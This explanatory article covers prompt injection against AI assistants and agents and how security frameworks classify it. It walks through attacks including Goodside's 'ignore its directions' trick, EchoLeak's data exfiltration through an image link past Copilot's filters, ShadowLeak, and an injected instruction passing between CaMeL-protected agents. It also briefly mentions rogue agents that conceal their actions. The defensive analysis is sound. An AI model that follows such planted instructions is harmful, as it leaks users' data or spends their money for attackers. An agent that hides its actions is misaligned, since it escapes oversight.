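As of late 2026, OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, and Amazon's service for running agents signs by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai verify signatures for the websites they serve, while Google is still experimenting with the system. Lumar describes it as niche on the open web, so a website cannot yet treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud. It can only distrust the name on an unsigned request when the operator with that name is known to sign. Websites that admitted only signed traffic would also shut out small operators, researchers and archives that have not set up keys.

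### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed this exact content. To identify the signer, the recipient must know whose key it is. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version with his own key, and the signatures would have been valid. Only a user who knew that Postmark used a different key or had published nothing on npm could have recognized the fake from the signatures. The owner must also have kept the key secret, because a thief's signature looks the same as the owner's.

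A signature does not show that the content is safe, since an intruder can use the publisher's own release process, as happened at LiteLLM in October. Pinning does not show this either, because it guarantees that a developer gets the same file as last time, including any backdoor already in it.

Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) makes a similar point about web traffic: a verified agent may still do something the website's owner does not want. The problem is worse when the agent has been deceived. If the agents in Hossen's tests had signed their requests to grant a stranger access, every signature would have been valid. A shop that receives a signed order from ChatGPT's agent can be fairly sure that OpenAI's software sent it, but the shop still has to ask the customer whether they wanted the goods.

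## Is prompt injection hacking, phishing or spoofing?

Prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, has features of all three. Microsoft has treated one case as a software flaw, which fits hacking. OpenAI compares the attacks to scams on people, which fits phishing. Researchers who looked inside several models found that the models treat outside text as if it came from a trusted speaker, which fits spoofing. Each view leads to a different defence. In tests, defences that rely on the model's judgement have repeatedly failed against attackers who could adjust their wording, while ordinary software that limits what the model can do has done much better.

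### One stream of text

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens. In the shop's support assistant, the company's software joins the shop's standing instructions, the customer's email and any help documents it has fetched into one sequence, and the model predicts the next token from all of it.

Developers use role tags to mark each part of the input as coming from the system's owner, the user or an outside source. They also train models to follow the owner's instructions over the user's and to use outside material only as information. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and although the training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in outside material, no separate mechanism prevents it from doing so.

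Suppose a customer writes about a broken kettle and adds a sentence that reads like a note from the shop's manager, telling the assistant to refund twice the price. A clerk would see that the sentence is part of the customer's email, and the model will probably treat it that way too, but this isn't guaranteed. If the model follows the sentence, it calls the refund tool with the shop's own permissions, and the payment software receives a normal request from an authorised program. This attacker needs only an email account, whereas the one in the earlier example had to steal a key before he could alter the help document.

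### From a translation trick to a flaw in Copilot

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore its directions and output a taunt instead, and the model complied, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Three days later a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and Twitter users quickly got it to reveal its instructions and make threats.

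In these cases the attacker wrote to the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document for somebody else's assistant to read. The paper showed that text on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat even when human visitors could not see it, and compared processing such text to running a stranger's program.

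The best-known example in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025 that one email to an employee could make Copilot send company data to an outsider. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak any material Copilot was working with, including the chat history and files fetched from the company's Microsoft services.

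Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the employee did not have to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot a question, it would retrieve the attacker's email along with the company's own files. Three safeguards then failed. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let the email through because the email read like a request to a human colleague. A second filter, which removed outside links from Copilot's answers, missed the attacker's link because of how it was written. The attacker had Copilot write the link as an image whose address contained the stolen data, because the application loaded images automatically. The third safeguard, a browser rule, allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft service that forwarded the request.

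According to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), Microsoft tried to repair the flaw in April, found further problems and finished in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers, and nobody has reported misuse. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

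Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as a variant of attacks that researchers had already demonstrated on a dozen products. He calls the conditions that allow these attacks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. ChatGPT's Deep Research tool met all three when a user connected it to Gmail. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make the tool send out details from the inbox. OpenAI fixed this flaw, which the researchers called ShadowLeak, in August 2025. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network might have missed it. There was no sign of victims in this case either.

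### The case for calling it hacking

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases. A website might look up a customer by joining its own command, written in the database language SQL, to the name the visitor typed. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database may run it. Both attacks are possible because the developer mixes trusted instructions and untrusted text in one string.

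Prompt injection can also have the same consequences as a break-in. EchoLeak let someone with no account read files that only employees could open, and the attack had to get past several technical controls, as hacking does. Microsoft's advisory described the flaw as AI command injection, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Treating the flaw as a vulnerability is useful because vulnerabilities get a severity score and a company responsible for fixing them.

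Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped in 2022 that model developers would offer something similar. Within days he wrote, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought such a separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way language models were then designed.

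The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) explains that databases handle commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model has no such distinction, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers used to SQL injection may therefore expect a complete fix, or trust a product that claims to be one. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises companies not to use a language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches, and he fears the same will happen with prompt injection as companies add AI to most of their software.

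Developers can train a model to keep instructions and data apart, but this gives no guarantee. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences, including one based on such training, on a small model with four billion parameters. On average, the most successful attack on each defence worked 21.7 percent of the time when the attacks were fixed in advance, and 41.8 percent when the attacker could watch the results and revise the text. Some of the defences that did best against the fixed attacks let through up to half of the revised ones. A small model may be easier to fool than a leading one, but the gap shows that a score against a fixed list of attacks proves little about how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts.

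### The case for calling it phishing

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a kind of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that early attacks were blunt commands, which newer models mostly ignore, so attackers now write plausible messages. In one email that outside researchers reported, the sender followed up on a meeting from "last Thursday", listed some tasks, and assured the recipient's assistant that it was authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

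The email presented its request as part of work already under way, the approach that also worked best in Tan and colleagues' phishing tests. OpenAI adds that filters placed in front of an agent usually miss such emails because the filter has to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and hears from dishonest customers all day. Employers train the worker but also limit the size of refunds, because they expect some dishonest customers to succeed. The comparison fits the shop's assistant well. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

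The Decoder called that comparison misleading, and there are good reasons to doubt it. People who fall for a scam usually believe something false, such as that their manager needs a password. GPT-3 stopped translating in response to a sentence that gave no reason to stop. Scammers also have to persuade each person separately, whereas wording that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others.

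If prompt injection is phishing, the remedies are better judgement by the model and confirmation by the user. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, tests the judgement of several models, including four versions of the company's own Gemini. The paper notes that some recent models resist nearly all the attacks that people devised in a public competition. The researchers instead had a group of AI agents write attacks, try them on the target, share notes and improve the best ones.

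In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, so the models could not resist just by recognising that an action was dangerous. For example, the attacker might try to trick an assistant booking a tutor into recording someone's vital signs. Even the most robust models remained vulnerable to the strongest attackers, and every model resisted fewer attacks as the attackers became more capable. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed very little resistance, although they do well on standard tests of ability.

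These results may exaggerate the danger to real users. The researchers switched off the safeguards that Google places around Gemini, and a model that agrees to record vital signs might still refuse to send out a password. However, harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

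OpenAI also relies on confirmation. When ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in a conversation to an outside address, the software either shows the user the information and asks for approval or blocks the request. OpenAI's article describing this safeguard gives no figures on how well it works. Confirmation depends on the software detecting that data is about to leave. In EchoLeak, Copilot's users could not refuse because the data left in a request for an image.

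### The case for calling it spoofing

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that prompt injection deceives the model into treating outside text as the words of a trusted speaker. They propose that a model identifies the speaker by how the text sounds and largely ignores the tag that gives its real source.

To test this, they needed to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags in turn and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag itself. When applied to real conversations, it identified the speakers correctly.

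The researchers then took messages that people had written to chatbots and tagged them as output from a tool, as if the model had found them on a web page. If the model relied on the tag, the probe should have stopped identifying the text as a user's. In four models, the probe still assigned a probability of 76 to 88 percent that the text came from the user, and at most 20 percent that it came from a tool.

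They also tested whether this confusion leads to successful attacks. They hid a command in web pages that an agent had to summarise. The command told the agent to send a private file to an outside server, and they introduced it in 212 different ways, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. The attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when the probe scored the command as least like a user's speech, and 70 percent of the time when it scored the command as most like a user's speech.

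This explains the kettle email better than the other two views do. A sentence phrased as an instruction from the shop may be enough, without the customer having to defeat a filter or invent a convincing story. An honest request in the right tone may also be enough, in which case the attacker has not claimed a false identity. The evidence comes from open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far it applies to the largest commercial ones. Those models resist many familiar attacks, but Ye and colleagues think they do so by memorising what attacks look like, which would explain why new wording gets through.

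An obvious defense against spoofing is to mark where text came from. One technique, spotlighting, adds special markers that distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Another defense, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that an automated attacker that kept revising its text succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Human testers found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

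Ye and colleagues' findings suggest why marking can fail. A marker is one more label in the model's input, and the models they studied gave labels less weight than style. Marking is still worthwhile because it makes an attack harder, as David C points out, but a company should not treat it as a reason to give an assistant more power.

### The confused deputy

An older idea from computer security describes prompt injection without requiring us to decide whether anyone was hacked or deceived. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, at a company that rented out computing time. Users could name a file where the compiler would save extra output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system folder, which held its statistics and the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the place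 for his output, the compiler overwrote it.

The user could not have written to that file himself, but the compiler could. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the company and the user who ran it, but could not specify which authority to use for each file. A list of protected file names would have needed constant updating. He proposed giving a program a separate permission for each file, which he called a capability. The user would supply a capability for his own output file, and the compiler could write the output only with that capability.

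The shop's assistant is in the same position, because it serves the shop while handling requests from customers. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", because changing the compiler's permissions could solve its problem, but no known change stops a model from being confused. He therefore recommends limiting the damage. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, which he credits to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

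Under this rule, the assistant could refund the customer who sent the email only for an order she had placed, up to the price she paid and to the card she used. A fake note from the manager would gain her nothing. The shop would still have to confirm that she placed the order, since anyone can fake the sender of an email. The rule would not have stopped the thief who edited the help folder, because the system would have treated his text as the shop's own. The rule would also deny an assistant that reads mail from strangers access to private files and the ability to write to other people, which are the main reasons many users want one.

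### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to keep more of those abilities. It uses one language model that gets the user's request but no outside text and writes a short program to carry it out, and a second that reads the outside text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can check the data against the owner's rules before the program uses a tool.

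For the kettle refund, the program might have the second model extract the order number from the email, then look up the order and refund the card that paid for it. A sentence in the email could make the second model extract the wrong number, but it could not add a payment. A fixed program suits refunds better than tasks where the next step depends on what a document says, because the program's author has to foresee every possibility.

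Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that this protection can disappear when several agents work together. They asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague named Julie a summary of some job applicants. An instruction hidden in the applicant database passed harmlessly through two of the agents as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it sent the applicants' details to Julie and also emailed them to an outside address.

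The researchers solved this by having agents pass instructions and outside data to each other separately, with the data's origin attached. On a benchmark they built for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used it on its own and 0.0 percent with the new method. The 0.2 percent probably understates the weakness, because an attacker who knows about it can target it, as the applicant test did. The added protection made the agents less useful, though the loss was small for the strongest models. The researchers set no rules about where data could go, so an attacker could still corrupt the content of a message that the plan allowed.

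Software can also check what a model produces. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A check in the application's code that examined each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. Such a check is easiest to write when the owner knows exactly which information must not get out, and much harder to write for an assistant that handles a whole company's files.

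Ordinary code can have mistakes too. Microsoft's link filter failed in EchoLeak because it did not recognise one way of writing a link. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has since changed Copilot to remove such links from outside emails. There is no comparable fix for a model that follows a stranger's sentence because it sounds like an instruction.

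## How do the security frameworks classify these threats?

Security frameworks sort threats in different ways to suit their users' work, so one theft can correctly have a different label in each. No major framework uses hacking, phishing and spoofing as its three main categories. STRIDE sorts threats by the property an attack violates, and spoofing is one of its six categories. VERIS sorts them by what the attacker did, and its categories include hacking and social engineering, which covers phishing. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. MITRE's catalogues sort by the step of the attack, and OWASP ranks the risks to an application.

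### STRIDE: which property fails

Microsoft engineers Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE in 1999 for software designers. The name combines the initials of six kinds of threat. Designers draw the parts of a planned system and the connections between them, then consider each kind of threat for each part.

| Heading | Property it violates | Example in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger registers an abandoned Hugging Face account name and publishes a model under it |
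| Tampering | Integrity | Someone plants documents in the training data |
| Repudiation | Accountability | An intruder uses a developer's key, so the logs name her and not him |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An attacker finds out that a patient's record was in the training data |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thieves use up a company's quota with a model provider |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer's email gets an assistant to pay a refund that only a manager could approve |

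STRIDE's "spoofing" category covers programs and machines as well as people, so it includes both forged satellite signals and fake emails. Phishing has no category of its own. A phishing email counts as spoofing if its sender is fake, and the loss of the password counts as information disclosure. A contractor who borrows a password under his own name hasn't faked anything until he logs in as somebody else, so designers could easily overlook him before then. Hacking has no category either, because a break-in can violate any of the six security properties STRIDE covers.

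The security company Sophos applied STRIDE to AI systems in an article written while OWASP was drafting its first list of risks for language models. Dataset poisoning was easy to classify as tampering, and copying a model through its answers as information disclosure. Prompt injection was harder to classify. The article's table lists it under spoofing and tampering, but the text describes it as spoofing and information disclosure. The article puts deepfakes under repudiation, which is odd, since using a deepfake to fool a face-recognition system is spoofing an identity.

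These inconsistencies do little harm when designers use STRIDE in a meeting. Prompt injection can violate several security properties, and a designer who considers it under each relevant heading may think of more defences. But anyone who used STRIDE to count attacks would count some of them more than once.

### VERIS: what the attacker did

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is the scheme behind Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Investigators use it after an incident to record who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how. It sorts actions into seven kinds: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. An incident can involve several of them, so investigators would record the theft from the shop as both social and hacking.

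VERIS defines hacking as gaining access to information assets, or harming them, by getting round "logical security mechanisms", a phrase IRMI also uses. Social actions exploit people through deception, manipulation or intimidation. Phishing is one variety, and another is pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to get what he wants. Misuse means that someone with trusted access used it for a purpose the organisation did not intend.

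Spoofing is not one of the seven actions. If an attacker fakes the sender of an email, the investigator records a social action. A laser that blinds a car's LiDAR is harder to classify, because it doesn't deceive a person or bypass a software barrier. It would probably count as a physical action, a category that covers attacks that depend on being near the target.

VERIS also treats people as assets. When an employee falls for a phishing email, it counts the change in her behaviour as a loss of integrity. An agent that approves a stranger's access request is manipulated in a similar way, but it is software, and VERIS defines social actions as involving human beings. An investigator could stretch that definition, classify the attack as hacking, or classify it as misuse by the agent. If investigators choose differently, their statistics on attacks against agents will not be comparable.

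### NIST's taxonomy: goal, access and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can do or access, and what the attacker knows. They divide systems into predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

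The distillation campaigns against Claude illustrate all five. Claude is generative, and the copying happened after its release. The copiers wanted the model's abilities, which this taxonomy classifies as a privacy goal. They could send queries but did not know the weights, a condition researchers call black-box. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights.

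The taxonomy's index lists availability violations, integrity violations and privacy compromises for predictive AI, and adds misuse for generative AI. Both parts also have a heading for supply-chain attacks, although a supply chain is only a route to such goals.

Sorting attacks by goal can put the same method under several headings. Prompt injection appears under four of the five headings for generative AI, because an attacker can use it to disable an assistant, corrupt its work, steal from it or get forbidden output. It has the same identifier, NISTAML.018, each time, so a reader can see that it is one attack, but model poisoning has a different identifier under each of its three headings.

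The index also has some surprising gaps. It lists evasion only under predictive AI, which covers attacks on stop-sign and face recognition but not a chatbot that misreads an altered photograph. It also lists model extraction only under predictive AI, even though the largest known campaigns copied generative models. The only entry under supply-chain attacks is model poisoning, so that category doesn't cover malicious packages like the ones that hit LiteLLM. The index deliberately leaves out stolen passwords and phishing of staff.

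An earlier edition of Vassilev and colleagues' work classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, which Willison (2024) thought was wrong. A user who jailbreaks a model persuades it to break its own rules, whereas in prompt injection, as Willison uses the term, an attacker subverts an application that somebody else built. The 2025 edition discusses jailbreaking in a section on "direct prompting attacks", a less contentious name, but its index still lists prompt injection under misuse. The distinction matters to a company choosing a defence, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against jailbreaking but does little against an injected request that looks harmless, such as sending a file to a new address.

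### MITRE's catalogues: the steps of an attack

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a general catalogue of what attackers do, and ATLAS, a separate one for attacks on AI. Both divide an attack into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each step, and techniques, which are the ways to achieve them. For example, an attacker might steal a password (a technique) to get into a system (a tactic). An attacker can skip tactics or repeat them.

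MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) had 16 tactics in its July data. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK:

- Before the break-in: Reconnaissance and Resource Development.
- Getting in and staying in: Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion and Credential Access.
- Moving around: Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, and Command and Control.
- The result: Exfiltration, which means getting data out, and Impact.

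AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no counterpart in ATT&CK. Model access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to physical access to the place where a system collects its data. By that definition, someone who can put stickers on a stop sign has access to the models in passing cars. Staging covers preparations such as training a substitute model or crafting an altered input. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, where defenders have little chance of stopping it.

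These two are the oldest tactics in ATLAS, dating from 2021. The four that MITRE has added since 2023 (Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Command and Control, and Lateral Movement) all come from ATT&CK. MITRE added Lateral Movement in October 2025, noting in its entry that AI agents are attractive targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. As AI systems have gained tools and credentials, attacks on them have come to look more like attacks on ordinary company networks.

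ATLAS labels each technique with the kind of system it applies to. It labels phishing, impersonation and masquerading (making something malicious look legitimate) "Enterprise" and links each to the matching ATT&CK entry. It labels prompt injection as applying to generative and agentic AI. ATLAS therefore treats deceiving an employee and deceiving an agent as separate techniques, even when the same email does both.

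The catalogue is also changing quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for agents and language models. ATLAS now comes out monthly and lets users filter techniques by maturity. Frequent updates help defenders keep up, but companies that label incidents using ATLAS have to note which version they used.

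ATT&CK now covers some of the same threats. In the spring of 2026, it mentioned prompt injection in passing, in an entry on invisible characters reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The entry noted that attackers may use these characters to hide injected instructions in emails and documents. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added techniques that involve AI and a campaign describing an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection as new entries under Execution.

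Rees's copy of the matrix lists phishing twice, under Initial Access when the attacker wants to get in, and under Reconnaissance, as Phishing for Information, when the attacker only wants information. Masquerading and Social Engineering come under Stealth because the attacker uses a false identity in these techniques to avoid notice. Hacking has no entry of its own because most of the catalogue describes it.

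Before the October release, researchers at Anthropic tested how well ATT&CK describes attackers who use AI. They took 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and matched each account's activity to ATT&CK techniques. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). Defenders have often judged how dangerous an attacker is by the number of techniques used, but this gap is too small to make that a good guide. The stage at which an attacker used AI was a better guide, because the more dangerous attackers concentrated on the harder work that follows a break-in.

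Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes attackers who use AI dangerous. Its sample included only banned users of its own products about whom it had enough detail, so it may not represent attackers in general. The study also covered attacks made with AI, so it does not show how well ATLAS describes attacks on AI systems.

### OWASP: risks to an application

OWASP (2026) released its third list of security risks for applications built on large language models on 3 August. The list links each risk to work by NIST and MITRE. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order of the risks.

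| Rank | Risk | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal or confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or package from outside is unsafe |
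| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone has corrupted what the model learned |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Users or attackers can run up unlimited usage |
| 7 | Misinformation | People rely on false output |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The application reveals instructions or other input meant to stay hidden |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The system that finds documents for the model is open to manipulation or leaks |
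| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

The list mixes attacks, such as prompt injection, with design faults, such as excessive agency, and with harms that need no attacker, such as misinformation. This is reasonable for a developer's checklist, because developers have to deal with all of them. The list includes neither phishing nor spoofing. Excessive agency has risen from sixth place in the 2025 list to third, presumably because more applications can now take actions as well as answer questions. Improper output handling has fallen from fifth to last.

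The OWASP ranking reflects how dangerous practitioners judge an attack to be, not how often it occurs. OWASP describes the new edition as grounded in thousands of real AI security incidents, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve prompt injection. Practitioners may still be right to rank it first, since it is hard to prevent and its consequences grow with each tool a company connects.

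OWASP's list for agents, from December 2025, includes more risks that involve deception. Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced its ten entries with short descriptions.

| Risk to agents | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent, as in EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope |
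| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a component that the agent loads while running |
| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted material changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | False messages misdirect a group of agents |
| Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through automated processes |
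| Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation leads a person to approve something harmful |
| Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or pursues aims of its own |

Spoofing appears in this list as a cause, since Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the messages between agents as "spoofed". Phishing of people appears in an unusual form, in which the deceptive message comes from the agent the person trusts, as in Hossen's tests.

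### NIST's Cyber AI Profile and the EU AI Act

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a planning document for whole organisations. It follows NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, which lists the results a security programme should achieve, such as knowing what equipment the organisation has and being able to recover from an attack. For each result, the profile adds what AI changes.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) sets out three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks made with AI. The first and third areas separate attacks on AI from attacks with AI, as Sophos also did in 2026. A shop's AI support assistant would come under the first area, for which Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*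 lists customer service as an example.

The Profile is not finished. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and said an initial public draft would follow in 2026. In August 2026 it was still gathering material for that draft, including a report on a workshop held in January. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes of the discussion. NIST had published its own taxonomy ten months before the workshop, but this evidently had not settled which vocabulary people use.

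The frameworks described above are voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness, to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and developers must take measures against these where appropriate.

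The article does not name hacking, phishing, spoofing or prompt injection. Its general duty to resist outsiders probably covers some of them, and a lawyer could argue that an injected instruction fits the article's description of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

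### The shop's theft under five frameworks

The table classifies the four steps of the hypothetical theft from the shop. The labels are interpretations, and another analyst might label some steps differently.

| Step | STRIDE | VERIS | NIST taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fake email and page get the developer's key | Spoofing; information disclosure | Social (phishing) | Outside its scope | Phishing, under Initial Access | No close entry |
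| The attacker logs in with the key | Spoofing; repudiation | Hacking (use of stolen credentials) | Outside its scope | Valid Accounts, under Initial Access | No close entry |
| He adds a line to the refunds document | Tampering | Hacking, with a loss of integrity | Control of a resource that the model reads | RAG Poisoning, under Persistence | Vector and embedding weaknesses; memory and context poisoning |
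| The assistant sends him the refund | Spoofing; elevation of privilege | No clear heading | Indirect prompt injection, violating integrity | Indirect prompt injection, under Execution, leading to Impact | Prompt injection; excessive agency; agent goal hijack |

The NIST column does not show how the attacker got in, so a company that relied on it alone might spend its whole security budget on the model while its developers kept pasting keys into web pages. VERIS describes the phishing and the login precisely but has no clear term for the transfer of the money.

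ATLAS covers every step because it includes entries for ordinary break-ins from ATT&CK. It describes the theft well but does not show which precaution was missing. OWASP's "excessive agency" identifies it, since the assistant could send refunds to any account. STRIDE's "elevation of privilege" comes close, but a designer would still have to work out the fix.

### Where the frameworks disagree

The frameworks disagree most about where prompt injection belongs in the sequence of an attack. MITRE places it under Execution, according to the copy of ATLAS in PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection*. ATLAS describes that tactic as running malicious code. An injected sentence is not code in the usual sense, though it can have a similar effect on an agent. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* complicates this placement by explaining that an injection can also give the attacker an initial foothold for later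 steps. MITRE's *Indirect* adds that the target may be the system or an unsuspecting user.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-authors treat prompt injection as the way attackers gain initial access. The Berkman Klein Center's *Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) summarises their seven-step scheme: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on the objective. They recommend that defenders assume the injection will succeed and try to stop the attack at a later step, for example by restricting what an agent may do.

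MITRE's placement fits the shop's case better. The attacker was already inside when he altered the document, so the injection came late in the attack and he could only still be stopped at the payment. The seven-step chain fits EchoLeak, in which a stranger with no access sent an email and the injection gave the attacker initial access. A security team could reasonably use either, depending on whether outsiders can send text to the assistant directly.

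HiddenLayer traces some of this confusion to the idea of a tactic. Initial Access, for example, is both a phase of an attack and a goal of the attacker. HiddenLayer's own taxonomy of adversarial prompts records the attacker's objective separately from the techniques in the prompt, which makes sense because the same wording can serve many objectives. The company sells AI security products and has an interest in promoting its own vocabulary, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

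The frameworks also classify model extraction differently. NIST's taxonomy treats it as a compromise of privacy and STRIDE as information disclosure, both of which emphasize what the owner loses. OWASP's 2025 list discusses it under unbounded consumption, alongside attacks that run up a company's bill. A company that sees extraction as a leak may assign it to data-protection staff, while one that sees it as overuse may leave it to whoever sets usage limits.

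MITRE's two catalogues also no longer match. ATLAS's July data still had a tactic called Defense Evasion, linked to the ATT&CK tactic of that name, but MITRE's *Updates* (2026) show that ATT&CK had split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment by April. Anyone who combines reports based on both catalogues has to decide which of the two new tactics each ATLAS entry under Defense Evasion belongs to. The frameworks also use the word "evasion" differently. In ATLAS, "defense evasion" means avoiding detection by security software that uses AI, while in NIST's taxonomy evasion includes putting a sticker on a road sign.

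### Which framework for which job

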